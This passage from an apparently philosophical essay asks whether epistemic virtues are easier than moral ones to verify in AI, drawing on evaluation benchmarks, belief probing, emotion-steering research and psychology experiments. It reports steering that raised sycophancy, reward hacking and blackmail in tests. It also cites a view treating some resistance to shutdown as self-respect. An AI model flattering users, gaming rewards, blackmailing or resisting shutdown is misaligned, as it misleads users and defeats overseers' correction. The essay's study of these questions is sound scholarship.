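| Only the nurses approve | 17 | 29 |
| Only the lawyers approve | 0 | 12 |
| Neither panel approves | 12 | 0 |

In the middle column, the lawyers are simply stricter. In the right-hand column, the panels disagree about 41 answers, and each accepts things that the other rejects. The two scores average 79.5 in both columns. Such an average is an example of what sociologists call "moral compression", a term *Governing AI through character* uses when an organisation turns varied moral disagreements into a single score, principle or trait label.

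Suppose the same model answers 100 questions about standard drug doses, and two examiners mark its answers against the same reference book. If one counts 88 right answers and the other counts 71, at least one has made a mistake, and they can find it by going through the disputed answers together. The nurses and lawyers can also go through their disputed answers, but each panel may stand by its marks, and they have no reference book to settle the disagreement.

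Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations of language models focus primarily on whether the models match human judgements. That standard is doubtful if there is more than one reasonable moral outlook. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, built a test that examines how a model reasons about a moral problem as well as its conclusion. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in a post also titled *MoReBench*, contrast it with tests in fields that have objectively correct answers. Scoring the reasoning is probably an improvement, since people who disagree about the verdict in a medical case, for example, may still agree that an answer overlooked the patient's wishes. But they still have to agree on which considerations a good answer must mention.

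*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and co-authors, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them *on the basis of* morally relevant considerations. The terms are not yet standard. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which is closer to what Haas and colleagues call performance.

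Driver's account needs only reliable performance, but she would still have a good reason to test for competence, because it helps to predict performance. The University of Alabama at Birmingham quotes the *Nature* paper's claim that competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". A system that advises on organ transplants might give good answers in tests because it has learned a clue that happens to correlate with them, much as a mammogram program might learn to read printed labels. Reliabilists have the same reason to check how the mammogram program reaches its answers.

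Haas and colleagues count moral pluralism, the existence of several reasonable moral outlooks, among the main obstacles, and say that systems used around the world will need a new standard. They recommend tests designed to disprove a model's apparent competence as well as tests designed to confirm it. Such tests could reveal that a model ignores the patient's wishes when a question contains a misleading detail, but they could not establish whether the nurses' panel or the lawyers' panel is right.

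The outcome account seems to offer a way out because it looks at results instead of approval. Researchers could follow the families for a year and record who slept badly, who quarrelled, and who had time to say goodbye. Both panels would accept these records, but they might then disagree about the value of the effects instead of the answers. For example, they might disagree about whether an honest answer that caused a month of misery and one good conversation had a good result.

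None of this shows that the model lacks moral virtue. If there are moral facts, one panel may be right about all 41 disputed answers, and the model may be better or worse than either panel scored it. The panels' disagreement does make the virtue harder to check for. A defender of the asymmetry claim who relies on that disagreement can say that examiners can establish epistemic virtues more easily than moral ones, but not that machines have them more easily.

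### Which truths matter

Critics of the claim can reply that factual tests also depend on contested values. Someone has to decide which truths are worth knowing, and examiners may disagree about that as much as nurses and lawyers disagree about honesty.

An answer key doesn't determine which weighting of the questions is correct. Suppose two programs each answer 50 questions about medicine and 50 about football. The first gets 45 medical and 30 football questions right, and the second gets 32 and 48. If every question counts equally, the second program wins by 80 to 75. If a medical question counts three times as much, the first wins by 165 points to 144.

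The reply is good, but it doesn't make the two tests equal. Values decide how much each answer counts in both tests, but in the moral test they also decide whether each answer is right. An examiner can avoid the weighting problem by publishing the medical and football scores separately, so that a doctor and a football fan can each use the one they care about. But if the nurses and the lawyers publish separate moral scores, a family still doesn't know which answers to trust.

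The size of the remaining difference depends on the questions, and the two studies of Aristotelian training include both extremes. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* points out that all reasonable ethical theories tend to recommend the same response to requests for help with theft or weapons, so examiners have something like an agreed answer key for those requests. There is less agreement about whether an AI system should accept being shut down without a reason. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, resisting counts as a danger, while the virtuous constitution treats some kinds of resistance as self-respect. A panel devoted to safety and a panel devoted to Aristotle could therefore give the same answers very different marks.

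Factual questions also vary in this way. Chemists agree on the boiling point of ethanol, but historians disagree about how much blame each government bears for the First World War. Scoring the accuracy of a program that writes essays on the causes of that war would be harder than scoring the moral conduct of one that refuses to help poisoners.

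## Emotion-like states inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Responsibilists deny that machines have epistemic virtue because they think machines have no motives, and Aristotelians deny that a care robot is kind because they think it has no feelings. Both denials depend on what happens inside a machine, which researchers can now partly examine. They can't observe a feeling, but they can record the numbers a language model computes on the way to its answer, change them, and see what the model does differently.

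*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026) examines Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) summarises the results. The model contains representations of emotion concepts, which are patterns in its internal numbers that recur across many contexts where a particular emotion is relevant.

An invented example shows how researchers can find and use such a pattern. A language model turns each piece of text into thousands of numbers, but suppose it used only two. These average (3, 1) when the model reads stories about frightened characters and (1, 1) when it reads other stories. The difference, (2, 0), is a direction that stands for fear. If a new text produces (2.5, 4), its first number is three quarters of the way from the average for other stories to the average for frightened ones. The second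 number doesn't affect this measurement. A researcher can also *steer* the model by adding (2, 0) to its numbers while it writes.

Sofroniew and colleagues extracted emotion directions from third-person stories, and these overlapped with the directions that represented the current speaker's emotion in a conversation. The model represented the other speaker's emotion separately. Related emotions had similar directions, and the main differences among them corresponded roughly to how pleasant an emotion is and how much agitation it involves, which psychologists also use to map human emotions.

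Steering along these directions changed the model's preferences and how often it flattered users (sycophancy), exploited loopholes to score well on a task without doing it properly (reward hacking), and resorted to blackmail in tests. The representations therefore causally affect the model's behavior.

Two of these three failings are partly epistemic. A model that flatters gives a welcome answer instead of a correct one, and a model that hacks its reward produces something that only looks like a solution. A defender of the asymmetry claim can still say that epistemic virtue *requires* no feeling, since a mammogram program can be accurate without any. But in this model, states that work somewhat like emotions influence epistemic conduct as well as kindness.

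Sofroniew and colleagues report "functional emotions", meaning behaviour modelled on that of people under emotion and caused by abstract representations of emotion. They do not infer that the model experiences anything. Zare adds that a representation of fear need not be the model's own fear, because the model may be attributing it to a user or a character in a story. A model trained to predict human writing may also have absorbed the rich relations among fear, anger and shame in that writing without having an emotional life. Steering doesn't rule this out, since the model would use the same relations to predict text. Zare thinks evidence of the model's own emotions would have to show states that track what has happened to the system itself.

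The lack of evidence about experience is a bigger problem for Véliz than for Zagzebski, whose account allows for unfelt motives. But a state isn't a motive just because it influences conduct. A headache can make someone snap at a colleague, but it isn't a motive, because it doesn't aim at anything. The steering experiments show that something inside the model can make it more or less sycophantic, but not that the model wants approval or truth.

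### When an internal state counts as a belief

Philosophers have thought more carefully about how to find beliefs inside a language model than about how to find motives. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) begins with the usual way of measuring human belief, which is to offer bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than if it snows thinks rain is more likely. A language model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear that it would care. But researchers can look directly at the model's internal numbers, often with a probe, a separate program meant to detect from those numbers whether the model treats a statement as true.

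Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating what a probe finds as a belief. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the state to match the facts on questions where one would expect the model to be right, such as whether Paris is in France. This is a condition because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. Accuracy is not sufficient, because other properties correlate with truth on any convenient set of statements. One group of researchers trained probes that were more than 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts, but none of the statements contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent.

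Coherence requires a model's states to fit together. A model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it is not, and rewording a sentence should not change the verdict. An examiner can test this without knowing the answer. For example, she knows that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd without knowing which. But states that track what most Westerners believe can be nearly as coherent as states that track what is true, so coherence doesn't single out belief either.

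Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects, from geography to arithmetic. Without it, a probe could not reveal what a model believes about a question that nobody has answered. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 open models and found that common probing methods did not find a reliable truth direction that carried over between settings. They also found that the models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically and have a third signal for statements that are neither.

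Use requires the model to rely on the state when producing its output. Suppose a shopper wants the cheaper of two record players, priced at 50 and 75 dollars. If researchers push the model's state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, and the model then recommends the 75-dollar player as the cheaper one, that is evidence that the state functioned as a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein also answer the common objection that language models don't have beliefs because training only taught them to predict the next word. They reply that a system can track truth as a means to some other end. Natural selection, for example, favoured people who left more descendants, and people still came to track the truth about many things. This is a good reply, but a responsibilist will notice that the defence lawyer also tracks truth as a means. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that true beliefs would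 help a model that wanted to deceive as well as one that wanted to be truthful. A system could therefore meet all four conditions without being motivated by truth.

### Feelings have no answer key

Zare applies the same conditions to the emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The use condition has the strongest support, because steering the representations changes behaviour. However, nobody has yet shown that the states coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act, as human emotions do. The coherence condition has partial support, since related emotions have similar representations, but it is unclear what full coherence would be, because emotions do not entail one another as beliefs can. The representations work for different speakers and stories, but this does not show that a single decoding method works across subjects.

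Zare argues that an emotion representation, unlike a belief, is not correct or incorrect about the world. The closest counterpart to accuracy is appropriateness, or whether the emotion suits the situation, which is a normative question rather than a factual one.

This suggests a new argument for the asymmetry claim. An examiner can calibrate a probe for belief on statements whose truth she already knows, but to calibrate one for right feeling, she would first have to settle which feelings are right. If epistemic virtue depends on belief and moral virtue depends on feeling, then epistemic virtue is easier to verify from a machine's internal states. This argument compares one kind of inner state with another and, unlike the original argument, does not rely on test scores.

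The argument still compares a reliabilist's epistemic virtue with an Aristotelian's moral virtue. For a responsibilist, it works only if the motivation for truth also has an accuracy condition, which it doesn't seem to have. If a man wants to know whether a rumour about his colleague is true, and the rumour turns out to be false, that doesn't make his wanting to know inaccurate. One can criticise it as prying, or as excessive when he has a patient to look after, but those are judgements of appropriateness, so a motivation for truth is like a feeling in this respect.

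A hypothetical model helps separate the two parts. Suppose researchers find a state inside it that seems to signal when one of its answers is wrong. The model gives 100 answers, 40 of them wrong. The state is active for 36 of the wrong answers and 12 of the right ones.

| | Signal on | Signal off |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 36 | 4 |
| Right answers | 12 | 48 |

The signal is correct about 84 answers out of 100, so it has an accuracy condition, but it works like a belief about the model's answers. Any motive would lie in what the model does about the signal. Suppose the model rechecks all 48 flagged answers when the user has plenty of time, but only 10 when the user is in a hurry. An examiner can't use an answer key to determine whether 10 is too few. It is clearly too few if the questions are about drug doses, but it may be too many if they are about café menus.

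A responsibilist can still find a smaller asymmetry here. The motivation for truth is not itself accurate or inaccurate, but an examiner can often tell whether an inquiry reached the truth it aimed at. Kindness aims at another person's good, and people disagree more about what that is. Zagzebski's success condition is therefore easier to check for carefulness than for kindness. However, Pritchard's lover of truth prefers weighty truths to trivial ones, so her success also depends partly on a judgement of value.

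Zare's contrast is also less sharp than it looks, because emotions have factual content. A visitor's sorrow for the widower presupposes that his wife has died. If she is alive, the sorrow is mistaken, just as a false belief would be. Zare distinguishes anger, which is about a slight to oneself, from indignation, which is about the violation of a norm, and someone can be wrong about whether a slight occurred. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* starts from the idea that pleasant and unpleasant experiences represent things as good or bad. If that is right, and if there are facts about what is good, even the evaluative part of a feeling could be accurate. People who doubt that there are such facts will side with Zare.

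Beliefs have their own standard of appropriateness. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking whether a model's beliefs are *reasonable* given its evidence, but chose accuracy because reasonableness is much harder to test. This choice is no problem for a reliabilist. But Montmarquet's conscientious thinker, whom an evil demon deceives about everything, is virtuous because she is reasonable. To verify that virtue in a machine, an examiner would need to judge what the machine ought to have concluded. So the new argument shows that accurate belief is easier to verify than an appropriate motive, but not that a good motive for inquiry is much easier to verify than a good motive towards other people.

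### What models report about their motivation

Some researchers have looked for motives more directly, by asking models about them. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,305 tasks in 15 categories, including programming, creative writing and deliberately tedious jobs such as counting to a billion. They asked five models, among them GPT-4o and two small open models, to rate their motivation to do each task from 0 to 100. In separate sessions the models did the tasks, and a language model graded the results. The researchers also showed the models their finished answers and asked how motivated they had been while doing the task.

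The models tended to rate coding tasks highly and repetitive ones low, rather than claiming enthusiasm for everything. When the researchers asked again, the ratings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.88. The ratings were also somewhat related to performance.

| Grade or measure | Correlation with motivation reported before the task | Correlation with motivation reported afterwards |
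|---|---|---|
| Completion | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Effort and engagement | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Overall performance | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Length of answer | 0.18 | 0.30 |

In another experiment, the models chose one of two tasks, expecting to carry it out. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average. Nahum and colleagues then added short statements before the tasks. One promised $1,000, and another said the task was probably too hard and there was no point in trying. Encouraging statements raised reported motivation, and discouraging ones lowered it by more. Discouragement also made the answers worse and shorter, while encouragement had mixed effects on their quality.

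Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave *as if* they have motivation, but explicitly do not claim that it exists as an internal state. That caution is justified, because most of the results have a simpler explanation. A correlation of 0.33 means that the ratings account for only about a tenth of the variation in performance, and a model's expectation of doing well could produce much of that. The models' ratings of their own mastery and fear formed a factor that was strongly correlated with overall motivation. If a model rates counting to a billion low because it cannot finish, and then does not finish, the rating was a correct prediction and need not have expressed reluctance. Ratings given afterwards may fit performance better because the model could assess its finished answer.

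The effect of discouragement is similarly ambiguous, because telling a model that there is no point in trying hard comes close to instructing it not to try. The statements were the same for every task, so they certainly caused the change in behaviour, but not necessarily by changing a motive.

The researchers asked 162 participants to judge 60 of the tasks. Some estimated how motivated a typical person would be, and others did the same for a typical AI system. The two sets of estimates were not significantly correlated, but the models' reports were correlated with both, at 0.47 for people and 0.39 for AI systems. Participants thought that people would be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter and that AI systems would not, but the models reported high motivation. Since a language model cannot physically do such work, the best explanation is that the models had learned how people talk about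 it.

The study therefore shows that the models' self-descriptions are stable and modestly predict behaviour. It provides no evidence about whether the models are motivated by truth, because they rated tasks and not their reasons for answering correctly. Nahum and colleagues suggest examining the models' internal workings next. The method Sofroniew and colleagues used for emotions would suit this well, since a researcher could steer a state that corresponds to high reported motivation and see whether the model then works harder on tasks it can already do.

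### Reinforcement and reasons

Philosophers can also look for motives in how a system learned, rather than in what it reports. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to do what leads to reward. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this kind of learning can give a system goals, while learning from labelled examples does not.

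His example of the latter is AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training it received an image, guessed the category and then got the right label. Its guess had no effect on which image came next. Butlin says that AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but pursues no goal. The same would be true of a mammogram program that learned from labelled images. Butlin's account is better than Van Eyghen's suggestion that an algorithm is motivated by truth if training reduces its errors, since training reduced AlexNet's errors too.

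A system that learns by reinforcement has to take account of what its actions lead to. Suppose a game begins with a choice. Picking up a coin earns 3 points and ends the game. Opening a door earns nothing but leads to a room with a chest, and opening the chest earns 10. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the value of each action and corrects it by the following amount:

reward now + (discount × estimated value of the best next action) − current estimate

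Suppose the estimates start at 0, the discount is 0.9, and the system adopts each correction in full. When it first opens the chest, the correction is 10 + 0 − 0, so the chest is now worth 10. The next time it opens the door, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so the door is worth 9. From then on the system prefers the door to the coin, although opening the door never gives a reward. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour. In his view, an entity is an agent if it has learned to select outputs in a way that is sensitive to their consequences over a series of steps.

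Butlin judges whether a system is an agent by its history. If a program were trained on labelled examples to copy every move of the game-playing system, he would deny that the copy is an agent, because its learning never responded to consequences. For the same reason, he denies agency to language models that have only learned to predict the next word. However, developers often train these models further by reinforcement. According to lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, he considers chatbots trained this way to be agents, with the qualification that their training rewards responses to single prompts and not whole conversations.

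Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and argues that some of these systems, those that search ahead using a model of their surroundings, can act for reasons. Such a system has learned that the door leads to the chest and that the chest gives a reward of 10, and it works out from these facts that it should open the door. The facts that favour the action also produce it, which meets the modest reading of acting for a reason. The system also comes closer to the demanding reading than a simple reflex does, because it represents what would follow from the action. Critics such as Purves and his colleagues can answer that representing a reward of 10 is not the same as appreciating that it is worth having.

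If Butlin is right, machines can in principle have motives, and the third step of the responsibilist reply is false as a general claim. The accurate mammogram program has no goal on his account, but a chatbot trained on graders' approval may well have one, possibly approval itself. Butlin describes a hypothetical chatbot that predicts how a user would respond to each possible reply and chooses accordingly. If it valued pleasing users, it would have a reason to praise a flawed proof, and it would be acting for that reason when it did so.

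Developers could reward correct answers instead. But Butlin says that the learning process functions to promote a form of feedback, so one could object that truth would be only a means to reward, as it is for the contestant who studies to win prizes. This objection seems too strong, because it would also apply to people. Human curiosity presumably evolved because it helped our ancestors survive, but that doesn't mean a curious person values truth only as a means to survival. What a process rewarded can differ from what the resulting agent cares about, and we need further evidence to tell which a given system pursues.

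Butlin's argument also applies outside inquiry, since a system could just as well learn by reinforcement to pursue other people's welfare. In practice, truth is easier to reward because developers have answer keys for many factual questions and few for kindness. This is a reason to expect machines with a goal of answering correctly before machines with a goal of helping people well, but the difference is in how easily developers can specify a reward.

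### Whether epistemic character needs a body

A goal acquired in training might still be too slight to count as character. Zare argues that three further conditions separate emotional character from the functional emotions in current models.

The system must regulate something that its own functioning depends on, as an animal regulates its temperature. Zare calls this regulatory embodiment, and the body need not be biological. A robot has something at stake that a model doesn't, because it can't ignore an empty battery the way a model can ignore a sentence about its battery being low.

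Character also requires continuity over time, so that what happens to the system changes it. An assistant that looks up last week's conversation in a file has a record of it, but Zare doubts that this is memory in the relevant sense unless the conversation has changed how the assistant evaluates new situations. Gratitude, for example, involves more than looking up the fact that a friend once helped.

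Finally, the system needs an integrated self-model that keeps track of the system's limits, history and commitments. Its values must be part of this self-model, not instructions that a new prompt could replace. Zare cites evidence that the values language models express become less stable as conversations grow longer, and that researchers can adjust a model's character traits by steering. These findings suggest that a model's persona can be changed too easily to count as a commitment.

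Zare presents the three conditions, which concern emotional character, as jointly sufficient, but concedes that their necessity is "argued rather than demonstrated". A reliabilist would not require any of them for epistemic virtue, since a program can be accurate without a body, memory or picture of itself. It is harder to say whether responsibilist virtues require them, and the answer differs for each condition.

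Embodiment seems the least necessary. Someone who values truth for its own sake does not value it because an error would hurt her, and a personal stake in the answer often makes people worse inquirers, as when a researcher's salary depends on a drug's success. Intellectual courage is an exception, because being willing to follow evidence even at personal risk requires having something to lose. An artificial stake might be enough. Zare suggests testing for one by giving an agent a computation budget that really runs out and comparing its behaviour with that of an agent that only reads that its budget is low.

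Continuity matters more, but it is less clear how much. A model could weigh both sides of a question fairly in one conversation and begin the next with no memory of it, and it would be harsh to deny that it had been open-minded. Herrmann and Levinstein are similarly reluctant to require beliefs to stay stable over time to count as beliefs. But other intellectual virtues take longer. Perseverance means returning to a problem after failing at it, and people often become humble by finding out that they were wrong. A developer could train a model to express the right amount of doubt, which would give it the disposition without the experience that usually produces it. Zagzebski, who requires a virtue to be an acquired excellence, would probably want more.

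Epistemic character seems to need a self-model most of all. A careful inquirer has to know which questions she answers well and which are beyond her. A diagnostic program that gives a confident verdict on a picture of the Teletubbies lacks this knowledge. The required self-model is narrower than Zare's. It has to include the system's reliability and its commitment to getting things right, but it need not include a vulnerable body or a sense of shame. The commitment must also persist when the prompt changes, so honesty that appears only when the system is told to be honest would not count.

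These differences give a responsibilist some reason to think that carefulness is easier for a machine than kindness, if kindness requires grief and sympathy that only a vulnerable being can have. They give much less reason to think that carefulness is easier than justice, which on Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's account also requires a stable commitment but no feeling.

Zare proposes a test of stability that would work for either kind of virtue. Researchers steer a system away from its usual behaviour for a while, then stop and see whether it recovers in new situations that do not repeat the original instructions. They compare it with a system that behaved identically beforehand, but only because a prompt told it to. Suppose they steer a model towards flattery. If it later goes back to pointing out gaps in proofs while the comparison system goes on flattering, its honesty about proofs was more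 than obedience to a prompt. Zare warns that recovery alone does not show virtue, because a vice can be just as stable, so someone must also judge whether the recovered behaviour is good. A mathematician can do that for the proofs, but if the experiment involved a care robot talking to a grieving man, the judges would first have to agree on what he needed to hear.

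## What people say about the character of machines

People call their chatbots clever, patient or two-faced whether or not anyone has examined the chatbots' internal states. On one reading, the asymmetry claim is a prediction that people are more willing to ascribe epistemic virtues to machines than moral ones. Psychologists have tested parts of this prediction, mostly on the moral side.

### JD the mechanic and JD the program

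For *Artificial virtue* (2020), Gamez, Shank and colleagues wrote fifteen short stories about an agent called JD, three for each of five domains: truth, justice, fear, wealth and honour. In each story JD is either a person or an AI program and behaves either well or badly, which makes sixty versions. Participants judged how virtuous or vicious JD was. The table gives one story from each domain.

| Domain | JD's job | Virtuous version | Vicious version |
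|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Assesses cars at a repair shop | Reports only the necessary repairs | Invents some faults and exaggerates the rest |
| Justice | Assigns breaks in a grocery store, longer ones for longer shifts | Follows the guidelines | Favours employees who have taken more money at the till |
| Fear | Edits articles and learns that many are fabricated, but the boss threatens to replace JD if this leaks | Tells another news website | Keeps editing and says nothing |
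| Wealth | Approves doctors' unpaid work at a hospital | Lets a star surgeon do it, though it may slow profitable research | Refuses, to maximise the surgeon's income |
| Honour | Writes a newsletter that recognises employees' successes | Plays down JD's own accomplishments | Dwells on them |

In one study across five domains, participants ascribed virtue and vice to an AI program more weakly than to a person, and gave more varied and complex explanations. *Can Mind Perception Explain Virtuous Character Judgments of Artificial Intelligence?* (Shank, North and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on the same five domains, with 613 and 584 participants. Judgements of AI were again weaker, for both virtues and vices.

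People judged the cheating program less harshly than the cheating mechanic, so they don't simply think badly of machines. They may treat a program's behaviour as weaker evidence of its character than a person's, perhaps because someone else built the program. Aquinas similarly placed the art in the maker.

Some of the gap may come from the stories. In four of the fifteen stories, the human JD is "experienced" and the AI is not. A police commander who orders a dangerous raid risks his life, while the "mobile AI command bot" in the other version risks only damage, so a participant could reasonably call the bot less brave without judging machine character in general. It is also hard to picture a program diverting a company's surplus into its "private accounts".

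A few sentences are weak evidence of character. According to *Virtue and artificial moral intelligence*, anyone judging virtue has to consider how an action fares in the particular case and how the disposition behind it fares in the larger context of the agent's life. Several of the stories describe repeated behaviour, such as what JD does every week, but none describes the agent's life as a whole.

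None of the stories tests a virtue of inquiry. The truth stories come closest, but the mechanic already knows what is wrong with the car and only has to decide whether to say so. The experiments therefore show that people withhold some moral credit from machines, but not that they would more readily credit machines with open-mindedness.

### Planning and feeling

Psychologists often divide the mental capacities that people ascribe to others into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to sense and feel. Research reviewed in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) suggests that people see AI systems as having moderate agency and little experience. Shank and colleagues found that both perceptions helped explain the weaker judgements of character, and that perceived experience explained more of the difference than perceived agency.

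This suggests a psychological basis for the asymmetry claim. If people ascribe kindness mostly to things that seem to feel, and carefulness mostly to things that seem to plan, they will ascribe carefulness to machines before kindness. But Shank and colleagues did not study carefulness, and their result about feeling may not be reliable. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports a randomised experiment that varied how much agency and experience a machine seemed to have. Participants judged machines more as they judged humans when the machines seemed to have more agency, but not when the machines seemed to feel more.

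The two results don't strictly conflict, because one concerns ratings of virtue and vice and the other moral judgements more generally. The randomised experiment is better evidence about causes, because researchers who only measure perceptions can't easily rule out that participants first decide a program is good and then credit it with feelings to match.

### AI replies under a human label

Another way to find out whether people value a reply less when they think a machine wrote it is to have an AI write every reply and vary only the stated author. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in nine studies with 6,282 participants, reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. In one study, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute and read a reply. The researchers told some participants that another person had written it and others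 that an AI had.

Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. They also gave lower ratings to "human" replies they suspected an AI had helped write. In the first study, the gap in perceived empathy was fairly small, at 0.34 standard deviations. Zhao's (2025) *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a student project with 272 participants in its final analysis, found a gap of 0.47. The average ratings were 9.2 out of 10 with the human label and 8.5 with the AI label, so participants still rated the supposed AI replies highly.

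Empathy in these studies has three parts: understanding what someone feels, feeling it with them, and caring about them. Only the first is an epistemic achievement. Zhao found that the AI label lowered ratings of understanding less than ratings of the other two, and that the drop for understanding could have been chance (p = 0.078). Rubin and colleagues similarly report that the label's effects came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

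Of the experiments described here, these come closest to supporting the claim that people grant AI epistemic virtues more readily than moral ones, because the same participants rated the same reply on all three parts. The support is modest, since the first of the original studies did not show this pattern, though a later one did. Also, finding a significant gap for caring and a non-significant one for understanding doesn't by itself show that the two gaps differ.

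When people compare machine writing with human writing, they often rate the machine's higher. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier study in which AI replies generally seemed more supportive than human ones, but people felt less heard if they believed that an AI had replied. When the replies were labelled accurately, AI and humans did equally well, so the effect of the AI label roughly cancelled the advantage of the AI's writing.

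Desmond Ong, a psychologist who reviewed such studies, explains AI's advantage in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* by saying that an AI is always available, never tired and always patient. Even so, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that people's preferences differed from their ratings, and Rubin and colleagues found that people who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human. Someone can find a reply compassionate without thinking that its author has compassion, and a widower who wants somebody to care about him is interested in whether the author does.

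### Moral advice from an unnamed author

When people rate a machine's moral advice, they can credit it with both knowledge and goodness. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist," an advice column in *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and no less nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such studies should be treated with some skepticism, given how difficult the column's questions are.

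Here the two authors wrote different texts, so the comparison measures how good the advice seemed, not how a label affects that judgment. Moral expertise is also an odd quality for testing the asymmetry claim, because knowing what one should do is an epistemic excellence, even though its subject is moral. A person of bad character can have some of it, so high ratings for expertise do not show that people think the model has a good character.

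Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked about both. Their 286 American participants read ten pairs of short passages that explained why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, was or was not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair and a university student wrote the other, which the researchers picked as the best of 68 students' answers. For each pair, participants chose which passage or author was more intelligent, more virtuous and so on, or stated no preference. The table shows the average number of pairs out of ten in which participants chose GPT-4, minus the average number in which they chose the student.

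| Quality | GPT-4's average lead |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fairer | 1.12 |
| A better person | 1.08 |
| More compassionate | −0.01 |

The order fits the asymmetry claim, with intelligence rated highest and compassion lowest. But the participants didn't know that a machine was involved, and only seven guessed a non-human source when the researchers asked who had written the passages. The ratings therefore show that GPT-4's prose sounds more intelligent than a student's and no more compassionate, but not which virtues people would ascribe to a machine. Even GPT-4's lead in virtue may be partly due to its polished style, as the reply *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues.

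The researchers then revealed that a computer had written half of the passages and asked the same people about AI in general. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was 2.62 on how likely it was that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence, and 2.38 on how willing they were to consider asking an AI for moral advice, even though they had just preferred a computer's moral reasoning to a student's. People's judgments of a piece of reasoning evidently differ from what they say about machines, so an experimenter who asks about only one will get a partial answer.

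### Whether a clever machine seems good

Ordinary people may not separate epistemic virtue from moral virtue in the way the asymmetry claim does. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, reports nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. The first four asked only about AI, while in the other five participants read about either a system called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. In one study, a breakthrough raises Tom's or OmegaAI's intelligence from low to superhuman. The researchers told participants that intelligence here meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are.

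Before and after the breakthrough, 362 participants rated moral competence and moral motivation on a scale from 1 to 7. Moral competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and justifying one's actions. Moral motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, to help and to be fair. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much the ratings increased.

| | Increase in moral competence | Increase in moral motivation |
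|---|---|---|
| Tom | 2.41 | 0.84 |
| OmegaAI | 2.51 | 1.75 |

Competence rose more than motivation for both the machine and the man, so participants did distinguish knowing what is right from caring about it. But they also expected a machine that got better at reaching its goals to care more about people, and they expected this more strongly than they did of the man. Another 365 people, asked directly how much each trait would change, expected about the same rise in motivation for both.

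Many AI safety researchers would call this inference a mistake because they hold the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Myers and Everett, who don't assume the thesis is true, note that more capable AI systems currently tend to match people's moral judgements better. They attribute this largely to deliberate training, so the public could be roughly right for the wrong reason.

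Another of their studies goes against the asymmetry claim. Its 353 participants each read about either Tom or OmegaAI. They rated the human higher on both competence and motivation, but the gap was larger for competence. Whether the agent was human accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation in competence ratings that other factors left unexplained, and about 10 per cent for motivation. If moral knowledge counts as an epistemic excellence, participants placed the machine further behind on the epistemic side. One could reply that humans have their greatest advantage in knowing human norms, and that the result might reverse for knowledge of chemistry.

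*Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence* supports that reply. In two of its three studies, participants were more likely to think that an AI had written an impression of someone's competence than of their morality. In the other study, this held only for positive behaviour. Judging either trait well is an epistemic ability, so people seem to doubt machines more on moral subjects, whatever kind of virtue is in question.

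There is less evidence about whether people say that an AI *knows* things. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer 2021) studies the guilty mental states that people ascribe to AI. In criminal law, these states include knowledge as well as intention. But someone who says that a program knew it would cause harm is blaming it, not praising its intellect. None of the experiments described here tests whether people see an AI as intellectually humble.

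### An experiment that would test the claim

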